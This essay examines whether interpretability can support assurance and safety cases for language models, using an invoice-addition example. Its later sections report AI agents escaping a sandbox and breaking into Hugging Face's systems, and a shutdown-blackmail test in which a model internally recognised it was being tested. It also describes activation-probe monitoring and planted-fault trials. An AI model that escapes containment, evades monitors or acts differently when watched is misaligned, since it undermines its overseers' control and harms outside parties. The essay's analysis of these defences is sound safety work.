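A case from medicine shows why this can matter. A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where extra treatment saved more of them. But a hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care would have sent asthma patients home. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the effect of asthma.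 A defender of opaque models could reply that the network predicted deaths accurately, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide treatment without testing it for that purpose.

Rudin's argument clearly succeeds for addition, because the school method is fully understood and more accurate than any of the networks. Language is a much harder case, because a sentence is not a short list of meaningful quantities, and nobody has a set of simple rules for discussing a contract as well as a language model can.

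Some researchers are trying to train language models that are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most weights are exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed the parts a given task didn't need, and the remaining circuits were often small enough for people to follow. Making the weights sparser made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers have not been able to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Llama 3.1 8B has at least 80 times as many.

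In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), researchers switch off one weight at a time, collect the passages on which this changes the model's predictions most, and have a language model describe what those passages have in common. The paper also mentions a newer design, with a sparse core and an ordinary output layer, that recovers more of the lost capability. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that, for now, interpretable models usually do worse than opaque ones on large and complex tasks. Another survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), rates the training costs of weight-sparse models as very high.

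### Where the two sides differ

Rudin and the reliabilists need not disagree about sums, because both could recommend a calculator. Both also want evidence that a system works. For tasks such as summarising contracts, their dispute depends partly on how capable inspectable models are, which could change. If weight-sparse models became as capable as ordinary ones, there would be little reason to accept an opaque model for important work. As long as they are less capable, a user has to choose between a weaker system that people can inspect and a stronger one that they can only test.

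The harder disagreement is about new cases. Durán and Formanek hold that a process reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal. But someone has to judge which situations are similar. Few people would have expected GPT-5 to do worse on 74-digit numbers than on 75-digit ones, or a Llama model to make more mistakes when prices were in lira instead of dollars.

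Critics of opaque models can argue that only the mechanism determines which differences matter. Reliabilists can reply that testers found both of these differences by looking at outputs, and that researchers have so far predicted few errors in large models from knowledge of the mechanism. The reply is fair, but testers found the differences only after the models had started making mistakes.

How much it matters that nobody understands a model depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone can correct it. A person who uses a model to draft a budget can recalculate the totals before sending it. People wrote the navigation software on Ariane 5, and anyone with access could have read it, but nobody checked one of its number conversions against the rocket's new flight path. The error appeared in flight, when it was too late to correct.

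## What could interpretability contribute to an assurance case?

The number conversion that destroyed Ariane 5 was safe only while the rocket's horizontal speed stayed below a certain value. In an assurance case, engineers must write down assumptions like this and give a reason to believe each one. They call it a safety case when it addresses whether a system could do serious harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

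*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for building such cases from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is established fact, such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

### A case for adding invoices

Suppose a company wants a language model to add up its suppliers' invoices without a calculator. The main claim in its assurance case is that the model gets at most one total in 1,000 wrong. The company needs several smaller claims to support this.

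| Sub-claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The test program knows the right total | A few lines of code that add the amounts exactly |
| The model is accurate on invoices like last year's | No wrong totals on 6,000 of them, drawn at random |
| It is accurate enough on other kinds of invoice | Targeted tests, and perhaps knowledge of how it adds |
| Somebody will notice if it starts making mistakes | Checks on totals in daily use |
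| The model in use is the one that passed the tests | A fixed version and prompt, with new tests after any change |

By the rule of three, 6,000 right answers in a row put the error rate on familiar invoices below 0.05 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That limit is half of the permitted error rate. If the model got every unfamiliar invoice wrong, the main claim would hold only if fewer than about one invoice in 2,000 was unfamiliar. If it got 97.5 percent of them right, unfamiliar invoices could make up 2 percent of the total. So the company needs some evidence, though not a guarantee, that the model is reasonably accurate on unfamiliar invoices, and last year's invoices can't provide that evidence.

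This is an easy case, because every invoice has a right total. Lee and colleagues also consider systems such as one that evaluates bids for government contracts. They note that when nobody is certain of the right answer, developers often argue that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces.

Their list of evidence includes a "mechanistic" family, alongside tests, expert judgement, formal methods and records from use. But they write that the internal mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal terms, so arguments that depend on understanding each component can't be fully applied. The template therefore includes a kind of evidence that the developers of large models mostly can't yet provide.

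### Deciding which invoices to test

Knowing the mechanism could justify a claim that the tests cover every way the model can fail. Quirke and colleagues found that their small addition networks sort each column by whether its digits add up to less than 9, exactly 9 or more. Suppose researchers showed that whether a larger model adds two six-digit amounts correctly depends only on the combination of these categories across the six columns. There are a trillion pairs of such amounts but only 3^6 = 729 combinations, so 729 tests, one for each combination, would cover every pair.

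For this to work, researchers would have to show that nothing else affects the answer. So far they have mostly found things that do affect it, such as close carries, the number of digits in GPT-5's sums and the currency sign in front of a price. Each gives testers another kind of invoice to try, but none shows that the list is complete.

An incomplete list is still useful. If the company writes that it tested runs of nines because models tend to miss carries there, a reviewer can see what it considered and object to what it left out.

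### Unfamiliar invoices

A proved bound that covered unfamiliar invoices would settle the third sub-claim, but compact proofs exist only for networks far too small to process an invoice. An explanation with a good record of predicting errors on new kinds of input would be weaker evidence but still valuable, though no account of addition in a language model has such a record yet.

The company could instead check, on each invoice, whether the model is using its familiar mechanism. Huang and colleagues' check on Llama 3 8B Instruct did something like this, but when prices were in lira, it would still have rated a wrong answer as safer than a right one in about one in seven such pairs. An assurance case would also need to state how many wrong totals the check misses, which is hard to measure for kinds of invoice that nobody has collected yet.

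### Noticing mistakes in use

A calculator can check every total, so the company doesn't need a probe that looks for errors in the activations. For work that can't be checked exactly, a probe might be useful, but proving that it is takes a lot of data.

Suppose that a model makes one mistake in 1,000 answers and a probe catches 90 percent of them. Only one answer in 10,000 would then be an undetected mistake. To show with 95 percent confidence that the probe catches at least 90 percent of mistakes, a tester would need to see it catch about 29 without missing any, which would take about 29,000 answers. Testing the model and the probe together, with no assumptions about either, would take about 30,000 answers to show the one-in-10,000 rate directly. The probe would make the system safer but barely reduce the amount of testing needed to show that.

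A tester could collect mistakes faster by using harder questions, but would then have to assume that those mistakes leave the same traces in the activations as mistakes on ordinary questions. Someone who knew the mechanism might be able to justify that assumption. Otherwise it is risky, because the probes trained on Gemma's bare sums did noticeably worse when the same sums appeared inside word problems.

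### After an update

Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations rely on models that another company maintains and may change without notice. These customers can't compare the old mechanism with the new one because they have no access to the weights. The developer could, but would need a method that detects any change large enough to alter a total.

Sun and Toneva's comparison indicates whether two networks probably use the same algorithm, but networks with the same algorithm can have different error rates. If an update doubled the noise that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B's estimates of carries, the algorithm would stay the same, but the model would get the carry wrong about 16 percent of the time instead of 2 percent when the true value was 0.9. Running the 6,000 invoices again would take less work than comparing mechanisms and would measure the new error rate directly. The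 comparison would add evidence only about invoices that those tests don't cover.

### Giving internal evidence to an auditor

Good findings about a model's internals help an assurance case only if its reviewers can tell them from irrelevant ones. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this with an AI auditor, the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B. The model had to write reports on what each of 60 passages from laws and policies about AI required, citing evidence.

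The auditor always saw the passage. In some conditions it also received "surface" evidence, which was notes and key sentences taken from the text. In others it received evidence from inside a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. This included labels for active units, the words that the middle layers were tending to predict, and the effects of pushing the activations in a chosen direction. As a control, Yoo sometimes shuffled the internal evidence, so that the auditor received evidence about a different passage without being told.

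Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. High scores are good except in the last column.

| Evidence supplied | Correct | Tied to the passage | Useful | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface only | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal only | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, shuffled | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited about ten pieces of evidence per report when the internal evidence was real and nearly as many when it was shuffled. In 39 of the 60 shuffled cases, the report was largely correct about the passage but seriously misused the evidence. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would have missed the misuse.

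The auditor also tended to cite evidence that was easy to read. It cited 93 percent of the available unit labels but only 3 percent of the entries about pushing the activations, which come closer to showing cause and effect. Yoo used patching to look for places in Gemma that affected its answers to simple questions about legal wording. Patching showed a clear effect for one of the two kinds of question, and that effect disappeared when the prompt was reworded.

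Internal evidence added little here, which is unsurprising because the passage already contained everything the auditor needed. Combining both kinds of evidence made the reports slightly more useful, but the combined package held about 23 items on average, compared with three for surface evidence alone, so the extra material may explain the gain. Yoo used one small auditor and did not test whether people would make the same mistake.

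The shuffled control would be worth copying in real assurance cases. If the invoice company's case included a diagram of the model's addition circuit, someone could replace it with a diagram of the circuit for a different task without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers approved the case just as readily, they would not have been relying on the diagram.

### What the laboratories do

Anthropic has used activations to question its own test results. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it tested whether the model would blackmail an engineer in a scenario where the engineer was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the model refused and didn't mention in its visible reasoning that the situation might be a test. But a method for turning activations into text produced phrases such as "safety evaluation context".

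The method trains two networks together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated more than 5 percent of the time that the model recognised it was being tested. In most of them, its written reasoning almost never indicated this.

In an assurance case, this evidence would make the test results less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. Finding no recognition would be less informative, since the method could miss some forms of it. The descriptions may also be inaccurate, because training rewards the two networks for rebuilding the activation, and a description good enough for that could still mislead a human reader.

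In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main safeguards as alignment training, containment and monitoring. Measures include reviewing training data, attacking the company's own sandboxes and tracking whether models notice that they are being tested. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

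Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs classifiers on the activations at every token a monitored model writes, and that the whole monitoring system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the runs it covers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes these classifiers as the first layer of monitoring. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and call in a person if necessary.

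OpenAI tested the system on records of an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this replay, the new monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. However, OpenAI had designed the system with this incident in mind. The replay also tested all the layers together, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

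A probe like this can be useful even if nobody knows how the model works. Outside help may bring OpenAI closer to understanding how its models work. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, the company that described Llama's addition module. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, but critics, including three safety researchers it had recently fired, object that the assessors' access is too limited.

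### How ambitious should interpretability be?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei argued that companies can't use AI in some high-stakes settings because nobody can set limits on its errors, and that better interpretability could help set those limits. He hoped that researchers would eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan, and Anthropic set itself the goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027.

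He mentioned an experiment in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. Many more trials of this kind could support or undermine his position. For example, someone might train a model to drop a carry whenever an invoice came from a particular supplier, then count how often investigators found the fault without being told where to look. They would have to find it in nearly every trial to provide strong assurance.

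Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to give very high reliability. One difficulty is that researchers who find nothing wrong inside a model may have failed to look in the right place. He still wants interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

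How much a layer of checking adds depends on whether it misses different faults from the others. If tests miss 10 percent of faults and an internal check misses 30 percent, together they would miss 3 percent if the misses were unrelated. But if the internal check also missed every fault the tests missed, together they would still miss 10 percent. Nanda should become more optimistic if internal methods repeatedly caught faults that good behavioural tests had missed, and less optimistic if simple tests kept catching the same faults as internal methods.

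His team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. It now picks practical safety problems, tries simple methods first and measures whether they work. The team had good reasons for the change. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that researchers had hoped to map all the concepts in a model, but different teams produced different maps of the same model. Attempts to use the maps for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

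ARC, by contrast, still aims for full mechanistic accounts. If someone met its challenge on the 432-weight network, and the method then worked on larger networks, pragmatists would have to take that aim more seriously. Continued failure on networks this small would count against the aim.

Others believe the obstacles to full understanding are smaller than they seemed. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that most neurons in modern language models have an understandable job. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counts these separately as "neuron poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of poles had one main job and only 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Some people at OpenAI saw this as a historic breakthrough, while a number of interpretability researchers thought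 it was merely good work.

Labelling the neurons would be only a start for an assurance case. Nikankin and colleagues' rules for arithmetic neurons did not let anyone predict which sums the models would get wrong. Cammarata expects understanding to build up as more of a model is explained, because each explanation will constrain the others. He could test that on arithmetic by using the labelled neurons to predict a model's wrong totals on new invoices.

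### Assuring the system instead of the model

In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby observe that classical assurance requires a thorough understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want to rely on the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts, called guards, that engineers can assure in the usual way.

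For invoices, the guard could be a program that adds the amounts again and rejects a total that doesn't match. The assurance case would then be mostly about that program, and the model's way of adding would hardly matter. But if the invoices are photographs, the program needs another system to read the amounts, and the best one is probably another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty, which also affects self-driving cars, where a guard has to recognise other vehicles. They suggest using several different systems so that no single one has to be trusted very far, though two systems may still misread the same smudged 3 as an 8.

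A tight proven bound for a network that could read and add invoices would weaken their premise that such understanding is infeasible. Their approach also depends on guards working, and the Hugging Face incident began when a sandbox failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that sandboxing alone can't be relied on to contain highly capable models, and describes several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails. An invoice program has an easier job than a sandbox, because it only has to catch wrong totals, while a sandbox has to contain a model that may look for a way around it.
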